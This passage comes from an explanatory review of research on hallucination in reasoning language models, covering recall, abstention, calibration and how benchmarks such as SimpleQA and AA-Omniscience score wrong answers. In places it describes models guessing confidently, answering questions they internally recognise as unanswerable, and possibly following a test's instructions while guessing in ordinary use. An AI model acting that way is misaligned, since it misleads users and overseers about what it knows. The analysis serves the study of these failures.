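Yao and colleagues attribute these differences to the type of training, and treat a loss of accuracy as a rise in hallucination. The pattern is clear, but the cause is less certain, because no base model in the table went through both a full and a partial version of the training. Three of the four fully trained models are also compared with a model that already works as an assistant, while most of the others are compared with a base model. If ordinary post-training reduces recall, the comparison would leave out that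 loss for R1 but include all of it for the distilled models. This can't be the whole explanation, because the larger GLM model gained accuracy even against a base model. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on released models because they couldn't afford to run the training themselves.

To test whether heavy retraining overwrites facts, the researchers measured how far each model's weights had moved on average. DeepMath-Zero's weights moved less than a two-hundredth as far as those of the larger GLM model, yet its TriviaQA score fell 20 points while the GLM model's rose. How far the weights move is therefore a poor predictor of how much recall declines, and some of the facts a model no longer recalls may still be in it.

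### Loops and mismatched answers

Yao and colleagues also identified two faults in the reasoning itself, which they call flaw repetition and think-answer mismatch. In flaw repetition, the model repeats the same mistaken idea in slightly different words until it runs out of space. Asked what Daemon Targaryen said to Rhaenyra about fear in an episode of *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero kept repeating an invented quotation and never gave an answer. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the reasoning. One distilled model hesitantly concluded that Freddie Keppard founded the Red Hot Peppers, then answered "Fred Hager". Yao and colleagues list Keppard as the correct answer, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's, so both names were wrong.

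A judge found flaw repetition in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's hallucinated outputs on SimpleQA and a mismatch in 4.6%. The rates for the larger, fully trained GLM model were 5.6% and 1.0%. Both faults were more common in DeepMath-Zero, which was only partly trained, but more than three quarters of its hallucinated outputs had neither.

### What accuracy leaves out

These results don't directly measure hallucination, because accuracy doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions. If accuracy falls by five points, the share of all questions answered wrongly may rise by five points, but it may also stay the same or fall if the model abstains more often.

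In Wei and colleagues' original SimpleQA results for two small OpenAI models, the reasoning model o1-mini was slightly less accurate than GPT-4o-mini but gave far fewer wrong answers. It answered 8.1% of the questions correctly and 63.4% incorrectly, while GPT-4o-mini answered 8.6% correctly and 90.5% incorrectly. o1-mini gave fewer wrong answers because it abstained on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o-mini.

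Yao and colleagues used SimpleQA's grading instructions, which include the label "not attempted", but they report only accuracy. MiMo-7B's fall from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA could therefore mean 30 points more false statements, or that the model often failed to answer, for example by repeating itself endlessly, which is useless to the person asking but doesn't tell them anything false. The share of failures involving such loops can be roughly estimated for DeepMath-Zero. The judge found flaw repetition in 14.7% of its hallucinated outputs on TriviaQA. If those outputs include everything that wasn't correct, the loops affected up to 9.6% of all questions, nearly half of the 20-point fall in accuracy.

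R1 scored 4.7 points higher than V3 on SimpleQA. The gain reflects real knowledge, but it doesn't show how either model handled the questions it couldn't answer.

Yao and colleagues measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and treated the share of responses that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for the larger GLM model, but rose for the partly trained models, from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B. For these two models, the consistency of the answers became a less reliable guide to how likely they were to be right.

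A further experiment trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be correct. Nine of the ten accuracies in the results table are identical to the models' own TriviaQA scores. This looks like a copying error, so the experiment can't be counted as separate evidence.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

It isn't obvious why reasoning should help a model name the winner of an award, since there is nothing to work out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) suggest that models have stored many facts they can't readily retrieve. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, one of which was that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

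Researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it an article up to the point where the fact appeared and having it complete the sentence or answer a question, with thinking off. They tested recall by removing the article and asking four questions, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis first played and which band first played at the Boardwalk). A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable responses were correct.

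GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% with thinking off, but only 11% to 12% with thinking on. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, compared with at most 20% of those that weren't stored. Thinking also helped more with obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20.1 points for facts from the least-visited pages and by 11.3 points for those from the most-visited.

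The gap between storage and recall is partly a result of how they were defined, since a model counted as having stored a fact if it passed either of two tests but had to pass all four to count as recalling it. The comparison between thinking on and off doesn't have this problem, and it is also better evidence about hallucination than Yao and colleagues' results. Calderon and colleagues instructed the models to give only a short answer, and fewer than 5% of responses were abstentions, partly correct or otherwise impossible to grade, so more correct answers meant fewer wrong ones.

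In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues investigated what the reasoning text contributes. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, sampling 100 answers per question in each mode. Their main measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If *c* out of *n* sampled answers are correct, pass@k equals 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A model that answers a question correctly 5 times in 100 scores 5% at *k* = 1 and about 42% at *k* = 10.

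Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both question sets, sometimes nearly doubling it at high values of *k*. This is good evidence that thinking helps models recall facts they otherwise could not. It is weaker evidence about hallucination, because pass@k counts a question as solved even if only one of 100 answers is correct, and someone who receives those answers cannot tell which one it is.

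Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2%, close to the 27.9% the model reached with its own reasoning. A single "Let me think." helped less, so switching to thinking mode doesn't explain all of the gain. The model seems to use the extra text for further computation, whatever the words are.

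The content of the reasoning matters as well. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with thinking off. This worked better than supplying meaningless text of the same length. With thinking off, for example, the model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal, but it succeeded when given its own list of the first nine. Recalling related facts apparently helps the model recall the missing one.

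The model may invent the related facts, so Gekhman and colleagues checked each one using a model that could search the web. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the reasoning texts with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared texts for the same question and found a smaller gap. They inferred this gap from a fitted line with a slope of 0.84, where 1 would mean no effect, but random error in the rates for individual questions would also pull the slope below 1. An invented fact probably makes a correct answer less likely, but by less than the 15-point difference suggests.

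### When thinking overturns a correct answer

Thinking can also cause a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked which country administers Christmas Island. The model correctly answered Australia with thinking off, but with thinking on it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

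They counted such changes for five sizes of Qwen3, using the same weights and questions in both modes. The table shows some of the results as shares of all questions. It also includes two further question sets, NQ_Open and PopQA, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test and model size (billions of weights) | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
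| TriviaQA, 1.7B | 12.32% | 5.38% | +6.94 points |
| TriviaQA, 8B | 11.74% | 7.50% | +4.24 points |
| TriviaQA, 32B | 10.22% | 6.27% | +3.95 points |
| NQ_Open, 8B | 9.42% | 8.12% | +1.30 points |
| PopQA, 1.7B | 4.09% | 4.10% | −0.01 points |
| GSM8K, 8B | 5.99% | 0.88% | +5.11 points |

Turning thinking on changed the smallest model's accuracy on PopQA by only a hundredth of a point, but its answers to about 8% of the questions switched between right and wrong. It lost more than a quarter of the answers it had got right with thinking off. On TriviaQA, the 32B model gained about four points, which matches the result Yao and colleagues obtained for the same model, but its answers to more than 16% of the questions switched. The same experiment therefore has plenty of examples for both people who say thinking introduces errors and people who say it corrects them.

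The table probably overstates how many of the changes are due to thinking. The model chooses its words partly at random in both modes, so even two runs in the same mode would differ on some questions. Suppose that, for a fifth of the questions, the model has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly in either mode. About 5% of all questions would then change from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, even if thinking had no effect. This randomness inflates both columns but cancels out, on average, in the net change.

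Some of the reversals must still be genuine. To collect training material for the 4B model, Wang and colleagues sampled six answers with thinking and six without for each of 76,523 TriviaQA questions. They kept a question if all six answers were wrong without thinking and all six were right with it, or if answering directly gave at least five more correct answers than thinking did. They found 5,660 such questions, or 7.4%, far more than chance would produce, but they don't report how many favoured each mode.

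Wang and colleagues call a change from a right answer to a wrong one "thinking-induced hallucination". The term is too strong because they count abstentions as wrong, and many of the reasoning texts behind these changes contain phrases such as "Hmm, not sure". If reasoning led the model to abstain, the change would count as a hallucination even though the model had said nothing false.

Yao and colleagues class Qwen3-14B as a model with only fine-tuning, and its base model scored 60.6% on TriviaQA. In Wang and colleagues' results, the finished model scored about 59% with thinking off and 63% with thinking on. If the two studies are comparable, training slightly reduced the model's recall, and thinking raised it above the base model's level.

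### Training for recall, and thinking for longer

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) also found that turning thinking on improved recall. On TriviaQA, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, and Olmo-3-7B-Think rose from 41.4% to 55.1%. A small model distilled from R1 gained only 0.9 points. The two large gains may be somewhat inflated, because Ma and Hewitt turned thinking off by forcing the model to leave its reasoning blank, and a model trained always to reason may do unusually badly in that condition.

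Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning on trivia questions instead of mathematics, which raised its TriviaQA score to 70.0%. Its SimpleQA score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. The reward was 1 for an exact answer, 0.5 for a response that contained the answer and 0 for anything else, so an abstention earned no more than a wrong answer. They noticed that the trained model sometimes guessed more accurately after brief reasoning. The training clearly improved recall, but the scores don't show whether it also made the model more likely to guess.

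Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to discourage harmful thinking. For each question, their method generates six responses with thinking on and two with it off, and scores each one against the average of all eight. A correct answer gets 1 and any other response −1, apart from a small bonus for format. If both direct answers are correct but only three of the six with thinking are, the average is 0.25, so a wrong answer after thinking scores −1.25 before rescaling. It would have scored −1 if compared only with the six thinking responses, whose average is 0. Including the direct answers therefore increases the penalty when thinking leads the model away from an answer it knew.

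Across six question sets, the method raised the 4B model's average accuracy from 22.8% to 25.5% and the 8B model's from 27.6% to 29.6%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with thinking on gained no more than half a percentage point from the same questions. On the three sets where Wang and colleagues tracked how the 4B model's answers changed, fewer went from right to wrong, which suggests that reasoning doesn't have to cause this kind of error.

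Making a model think for longer is different from turning thinking on. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models closed-book with varying amounts of thinking. For most of them, more thinking did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce hallucination, and it made GPT-5 mini hallucinate more. The paper attributes some of the errors to confirmation bias, in which the model invents details to support its first guess and becomes more confident in it.

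This is consistent with the gains from turning thinking on if most of the benefit comes early in the reasoning. In Ma and Hewitt's experiment, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning averaged only 94 tokens before the extra training. When Gekhman and colleagues varied the amount of filler text on SimpleQA Verified, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens and then steadily declined.

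## How abstentions and denominators change the result

Some tests report wrong answers and abstentions as well as accuracy. Different ways of combining these figures into one number can rank the same two models in opposite orders. This happened with the results OpenAI published for o1 and o3 in April 2025.

### Four outcomes and five measures

Some tests sort responses into four groups, which are correct, partly correct, wrong and abstained. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, give the example of a question about the energy content of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, where the reference answer is 24.8. A response of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it isn't precise enough, and "28.0" is wrong. A model that says it can't be certain without checking a table has abstained. SimpleQA has no partly correct group.

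Let *c*, *p*, *w* and *a* be the shares of all questions that a model answers correctly, partly correctly, wrongly and not at all, so that *c* + *p* + *w* + *a* = 1. The main measures are then:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* |
| Wrong-answer share | *w* |
| Error among attempts | *w* / (*c* + *p* + *w*) |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses | *w* / (*p* + *w* + *a*) |
| Net score, with a penalty *L* for each wrong answer | *c* − *L* × *w* |

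Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its wrong answers are 10% of all questions, 14% of the questions it attempted and 25% of the questions it didn't get right. Any of these could be reported as its hallucination rate. OpenAI seems to use the first, while Artificial Analysis, the company that runs AA-Omniscience, uses the last.

### OpenAI's results for o1, o3 and o4-mini

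For each model, OpenAI reported an accuracy and a hallucination rate on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, its own set of questions about people. The other measures in the table are calculated from these two numbers. All values are percentages except the net score, which is in points per 100 questions with *L* = 1.

| Test and model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error among attempts | Wrong share of non-correct | Net score |
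|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 25 | 30 | +31 |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 36 | 80 | +26 |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 57 | 75 | −12 |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 | 48 | 83 | +3 |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 | 51 | 100 | −2 |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 | 80 | 99 | −59 |

This assumes that OpenAI's accuracy and hallucination rate are both shares of all questions. The system card isn't explicit about this, and at one point it describes the tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. The two numbers can't both be shares of attempts, because they would then add up to 100%, and o1's add up to only 63% on PersonQA. If only the hallucination rate were a share of attempts, o3 would still have answered more PersonQA questions wrong, about 29% compared with about 9% for o1.

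On PersonQA, o3 is more accurate than o1 but does worse on every other measure, by a margin that depends on the denominator. Its error rate is 1.4 times o1's among attempted questions, 2.1 times among all questions and 2.7 times among questions not answered correctly. On the last measure, o3 even looks worse than o4-mini, although o4-mini was much less accurate and gave 15 more wrong answers per 100 questions.

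The net score depends on *L*, the penalty for a wrong answer as a fraction of the credit for a correct one. If *c* and *w* are the shares of correct and wrong answers, o1 and o3 tie when *c*₃ − *L* × *w*₃ = *c*₁ − *L* × *w*₁, which gives a break-even penalty of *L* = (*c*₃ − *c*₁) / (*w*₃ − *w*₁). On PersonQA this is 0.12 / 0.17, or about 0.71, and o3 scores higher below that penalty and o1 above it. On SimpleQA the break-even penalty is 0.02 / 0.07, or about 0.29.

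The break-even penalty depends on how many of o3's extra answers were correct. On PersonQA, o3 attempted 29 more questions per 100 than o1, giving 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. So about 41% of the additional answers were correct, although o3 may also have changed its answers to questions that both models attempted. On SimpleQA, only 2 of the 9 additional answers were correct.

The SimpleQA break-even is uncertain because o3's lead in correct answers may be due to chance. If OpenAI ran each of the 4,326 questions once, o3 got about 87 more right than o1, and under the rough rule, chance alone could produce a gap of about 129. o3 also got about 303 more wrong, which is well beyond chance. If o3 had no real advantage in accuracy, o1 would be ahead at any penalty for wrong answers. OpenAI hasn't said how many questions PersonQA contains, so the same check isn't possible there.

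For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues also proposed an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are correct. With no partly correct answers, it equals 2*c* / (1 + *c* + *w*). On PersonQA, o3's F-score is 61% and o1's is 58%. An extra answer raises the F-score if its chance of being correct is more than half the current score, so a model at 58% gains from any guess that is more than 29% likely to be right. o3 scores higher because its additional answers were right more often than that.

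The blog essay *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, written just after OpenAI launched o3-pro, attributes the rise in hallucinations to models abstaining less often, and argues that the extra answers are more likely to be wrong than right. The PersonQA results support this. The essay also reports that, among non-reasoning models, GPT-4o showed the same pattern of fewer abstentions and more hallucinations, while GPT-4.5 had fewer of both. It concludes that reasoning is probably not the cause.

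That is a reasonable argument against reasoning as the only cause, since models that don't reason evidently differ in how readily they guess. Training for reasoning could still encourage guessing too. The essay's further claim that OpenAI appears to have tuned its models to be overconfident is based on the same response rates, not on evidence about the training.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

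Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation in the research paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. In pre-training, a model learns patterns in text, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this.

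If a test counts only correct answers, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point by guessing a date and no chance if it abstains. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, an answer with a chance *q* of being right adds *q* − *L* × (1 − *q*) to the expected net score, while abstaining adds nothing. Answering raises the expected score when *q* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With *L* = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with *L* = 9, only if it is more than 90% sure.

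Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence *t* in each question and setting the penalty for a wrong answer at *t* / (1 − *t*). The model would then have an explicit threshold for abstaining, and evaluators could check whether its behaviour changed as *t* rose.

The incentive to guess can operate directly during training. DeepSeek's rules for R1-Zero gave an abstention the same reward as a wrong answer, which amounts to *L* = 0. This incentive may lead developers to produce models that guess, but it doesn't force them to, and some reasoning models abstain often. GPT-5-thinking-mini, OpenAI's own example, abstained on more than half of SimpleQA's questions, while the older o4-mini answered almost all of them.

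The next table puts that pair beside o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini from the original SimpleQA results. The numbers for o4-mini differ slightly from those in its system card.

| Model on SimpleQA | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error among attempts | Wrong share of non-correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 91 | 99 | −82 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 89 | 69 | −55 |
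| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 76 | 99 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 54 | 33 | −4 |

o4-mini is two points more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Its break-even penalty is 2 / 49, so it is the better model only if a wrong answer costs less than about a twenty-fifth of what a correct one is worth. A leaderboard that ranked models by accuracy would still put it first.

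Both of those models reason, so comparing o1-mini with GPT-4o-mini, which answers directly, gives better evidence about the effect of reasoning. o1-mini did better on every measure except accuracy, but its error rate on the questions it attempted was only slightly lower, and its tendency to abstain may come from some other part of its training.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a closed-book test that penalizes wrong answers. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One question asks which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case.

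An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources. It then revised or removed ambiguous questions and tested their difficulty on models from several developers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the questions could favour models in the GPT-5 family.

Each model is told to give just the answer, or to be clear if it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Abstaining follows these instructions, so guessing can't be excused on the grounds that the user seemed to want an answer.

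The grader, originally Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, treats hedging more leniently than SimpleQA's grader does. A model asked who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy might say that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, and the grading instructions count this response as an abstention. Under SimpleQA's rules, an answer that hesitantly named both the right footballer and a wrong one counted as incorrect.

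Other grading rules are strict or inconsistent. A software version of 1.5 is wrong if the reference answer is 1.5.0. An answer of 100.2 million is correct when the reference is 100 million, but 28.1 million is only partly correct when the reference is 28 million. Some answers that count as hallucinations are therefore just imprecise, although the same grader applies the same rules to every model.

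The main metric, first called the Omniscience Index and now the net score, is 100 × (*c* − *w*), so *L* = 1. It ranges from −100 to 100. A model that gives as many wrong answers as correct ones scores 0.

The table combines results on the original questions from November 2025 with two from September 2026. Accuracy and the hallucination rate are published figures, and the wrong-answer share is (1 − *c*) times the hallucination rate. Error among attempts is an upper estimate, because the number of partly correct answers isn't public. The net scores for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.5 Haiku are approximate.

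| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Error among attempts | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | +5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | 0 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 40% | 43% | +13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 50% | 15% | 7.5% | 13% | +42 |
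| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 63% | 51% | 19% | 23% | +43 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Among the models here that are definitely reasoning models, the hallucination rate ranges from 15% to 88%. The label "reasoning model" therefore predicts very little about how a model behaves when it lacks the answer.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which doesn't reason before answering, had a hallucination rate of 51% and ranked above Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast on the index. These models come from different developers, so this isn't a matched comparison, but the older model without reasoning handled questions beyond its knowledge better than some newer reasoning models.

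### What the hallucination rate leaves out

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, yet it answered more questions wrongly (about 22%) than correctly (16%). When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. Its rate was low because it abstained on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Abstaining is useful to someone who can look the answer up elsewhere, but the low rate isn't evidence that Haiku's answers are reliable.

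Claude Fable 5.2 has the opposite profile. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives it an accuracy of 79% on the current version of the test and a net score of 67, the highest of any model. The difference implies that about 12% of its responses are wrong. But only 21% of its responses are anything other than correct, so its hallucination rate is about 12 / 21, or 57%. Because the published numbers are rounded, the exact rate could be from about 51% to 63%.

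The rate can rise even if a model makes no more false statements. A model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 12 wrongly and abstains on 48 has a rate of 20%, because it answered 12 of the 60 remaining questions wrongly. If it then learns the answers to 39 of the questions it used to decline, it has 79 correct answers, 12 wrong answers and 9 abstentions, and its rate rises to 57% (12 of 21).

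A model can also give many fewer false answers than its predecessor without its hallucination rate changing. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both had a rate of 88%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was no higher than GPT-5's 39%, so it must have answered more than half of all questions wrongly, compared with about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro.

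Readers easily mistake the denominator of a hallucination rate. A DeepLearning.AI news item, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, describes the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, but also gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Right and wrong answers can't add up to 142% of the same total, so the two figures must have different denominators.

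A model can also get a low hallucination rate if it can answer very few questions correctly and abstains from most of the rest. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that answers directly, ranked first on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard with a rate of 1%. On the current version, LFM3-1.7B is third with 8%. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tend to have more knowledge but don't consistently have lower hallucination rates, so a model this small can top the ranking without being very useful for answering questions.

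Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, two large Google models, have rates of 4% on the current version. A 4% rate means that Argon answers fewer than 4% of these questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy on them, which is at most about a third of Fable 5.2's share. Argon's accuracy on the original questions was 50%, five points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so some of the improvement may have come from giving up correct answers. Carbon is evidence that a knowledgeable model can have a low rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked it first on AA-Omniscience at the end of October, and it could hardly have reached that position by declining most questions.

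The rate does have one advantage over the other measures, which is that easy questions don't dilute it. If the model with 60 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 abstentions also answered 100 easy questions correctly, its wrong-answer share would fall from 10% to 5%, its error among attempts would fall from 14% to 6%, and its net score would rise from 50 to 75. Its wrong share of non-correct responses would stay at 25%. That stability is useful for measuring what a model does when it doesn't know the answer.

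But different models fail different questions. Fable 5.2's rate covers only the hardest fifth of the test, while Haiku's covered more than four fifths of the original test. A fair comparison of how readily two models abstain would use only the questions that neither could answer correctly.

### More effort and less effort

AA-Omniscience v1.1 also lets readers compare the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis built it in October 2026 by removing questions that were too easy and the 600 it had published, adding new questions and correcting faulty ones. The new version has 3,000 questions and a new grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

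Fable 5.2 takes the top three places, at three different effort levels. The table's last three columns are calculated from the rounded accuracy and net score, and the final column again assumes that no answers were partly correct.

| Effort | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong-answer share | Wrong share of non-correct | Error among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% | 57% | 14% |
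| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% | 59% | 14% |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% | 13% |

More reasoning effort brought slightly higher accuracy and no visible increase in wrong answers. Chance could explain the small accuracy gains, and rounding could hide a change of up to a percentage point in the share of wrong answers. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that longer reasoning leads a model to false answers, at least for this model. All three settings use a lot of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen with thinking off.

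The GPT-5 comparison covers a wider range of reasoning effort but has fewer figures. At minimal effort, Jackson and colleagues placed GPT-5 among the ten most accurate models but criticized its high hallucination rate. At high effort, it tied for the highest accuracy and had a hallucination rate of 81%. GPT-5 therefore guessed readily at both settings, which suggests that reducing its reasoning effort wouldn't have stopped the guessing.

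### What a wrong answer should cost

Jackson and colleagues raise an objection to their own penalty. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in their paper. No model came close, as the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious 65%. They suggest that a future version might use a penalty of 0.5. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25, while one that declined every question would still score 0.

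How heavily a score should penalize wrong answers depends on how the model is used. Someone trying to remember the name of a film can check a guess in seconds and loses little if it's wrong. A doctor who asks about a dose and can't check the answer may prefer ten abstentions to one error. The net score also gives every wrong answer the same weight, whether the model gets a date wrong by a year or names the wrong drug, and gives a partly correct answer no more credit than an abstention.

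Models also aren't told the penalty, *L*. The AA-Omniscience prompt says only that an abstention is better than a wrong answer, which is true for any *L* above 0. An answer with a 40% chance of being correct loses points on average at *L* = 1 but gains them at *L* = 0.5. Stating the required confidence in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would fix this, although a model might then score well by following the instruction on the test and still guess in ordinary use.

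The choice of penalty also changes the order at the top of the current rankings. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon scored 42 and GPT-6 Astra 43 at *L* = 1. Astra answered 13 more questions per 100 correctly than Argon, but also about 11 more wrongly. Argon therefore leads once the penalty exceeds roughly 1.1, and its lead grows as the penalty rises. At *L* = 3, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6.

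Artificial Analysis uses a different formula when it includes the test in the Intelligence Index, its overall ranking of models. Accuracy is worth up to 10 points out of 100, and 1 minus the hallucination rate is worth up to 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). With the September results, Argon would get 9.25 of these 15 points and Astra 8.75, the reverse of their order on the net score. A model that refused every question would get 5 points. A model that answered every question would need to get more than half of them right to score higher, because even one mistake would make its hallucination rate 100%.

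## Questions that should not be answered

On PersonQA, the comparison between o1 and o3 depended on how heavily a wrong answer should count. Some tests avoid this problem by using questions that a model can't reliably answer. Better recall can't help with these, so there are no correct answers to offset the guesses, and the share of wrong answers equals Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate.

A question can be unanswerable because it leaves out a necessary detail, asks about something that doesn't exist, or concerns something newer than the model's training data. These cases call for different responses. A model can correctly deny the existence of something that doesn't exist, but the same denial is false if the thing is merely new.

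A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on unanswerable ones, so some tests include ordinary questions to check that a model doesn't decline those too.

### The early evidence against reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) provides much of the evidence that training for reasoning discourages abstention. It contains 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much of a drug to give it and the dose is prescribed per kilogram.

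They also adapted three existing tests of mathematics and science by deleting everything before the final question. A problem about a shopping trip might be reduced to asking how much money was left. "I don't know" counted as an abstention, as did a caveat or a partial answer that pointed out the missing information.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, with the models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B. Abstention on questions that should not be answered dropped by 24% on average. It dropped even on the mathematics and science questions, where the reasoning models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

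When the researchers cut off s1.1's reasoning at points between 512 and 4,096 tokens, longer reasoning made the model more accurate on answerable questions. But its abstention rate did not improve on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and fell on another. R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort levels were mixed.

Reinforcement learning may be part of the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the versions of the open model Tülu 3 that its developers released after each stage of training. The model abstained less often after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, mostly to mathematics problems. According to Fan and colleagues, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, a 2025 paper by Song, Shi and Zhao, also warned that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions.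 This is consistent with the incentive to guess in DeepSeek's rules for R1-Zero. A model trained mainly on solvable problems also gets little practice at recognizing unsolvable ones.

Reasoning models may recognize that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. Kirichenko and colleagues found reasoning texts that expressed uncertainty but ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. A prompt that described when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, so instructions can correct at least part of the problem.

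The 24% figure is good evidence about those two models but weaker evidence about reasoning models in general. Both models learned to reason by fine-tuning alone, the kind of partial training that Yao and colleagues found tended to damage recall. The judge, a small Llama model, matched human labels 88% of the time, but that check used responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. The comparison also can't separate the effect of thinking from the effect of retraining, because it didn't test the same weights with and without thinking.

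### Three responses to a question about copper horse armor

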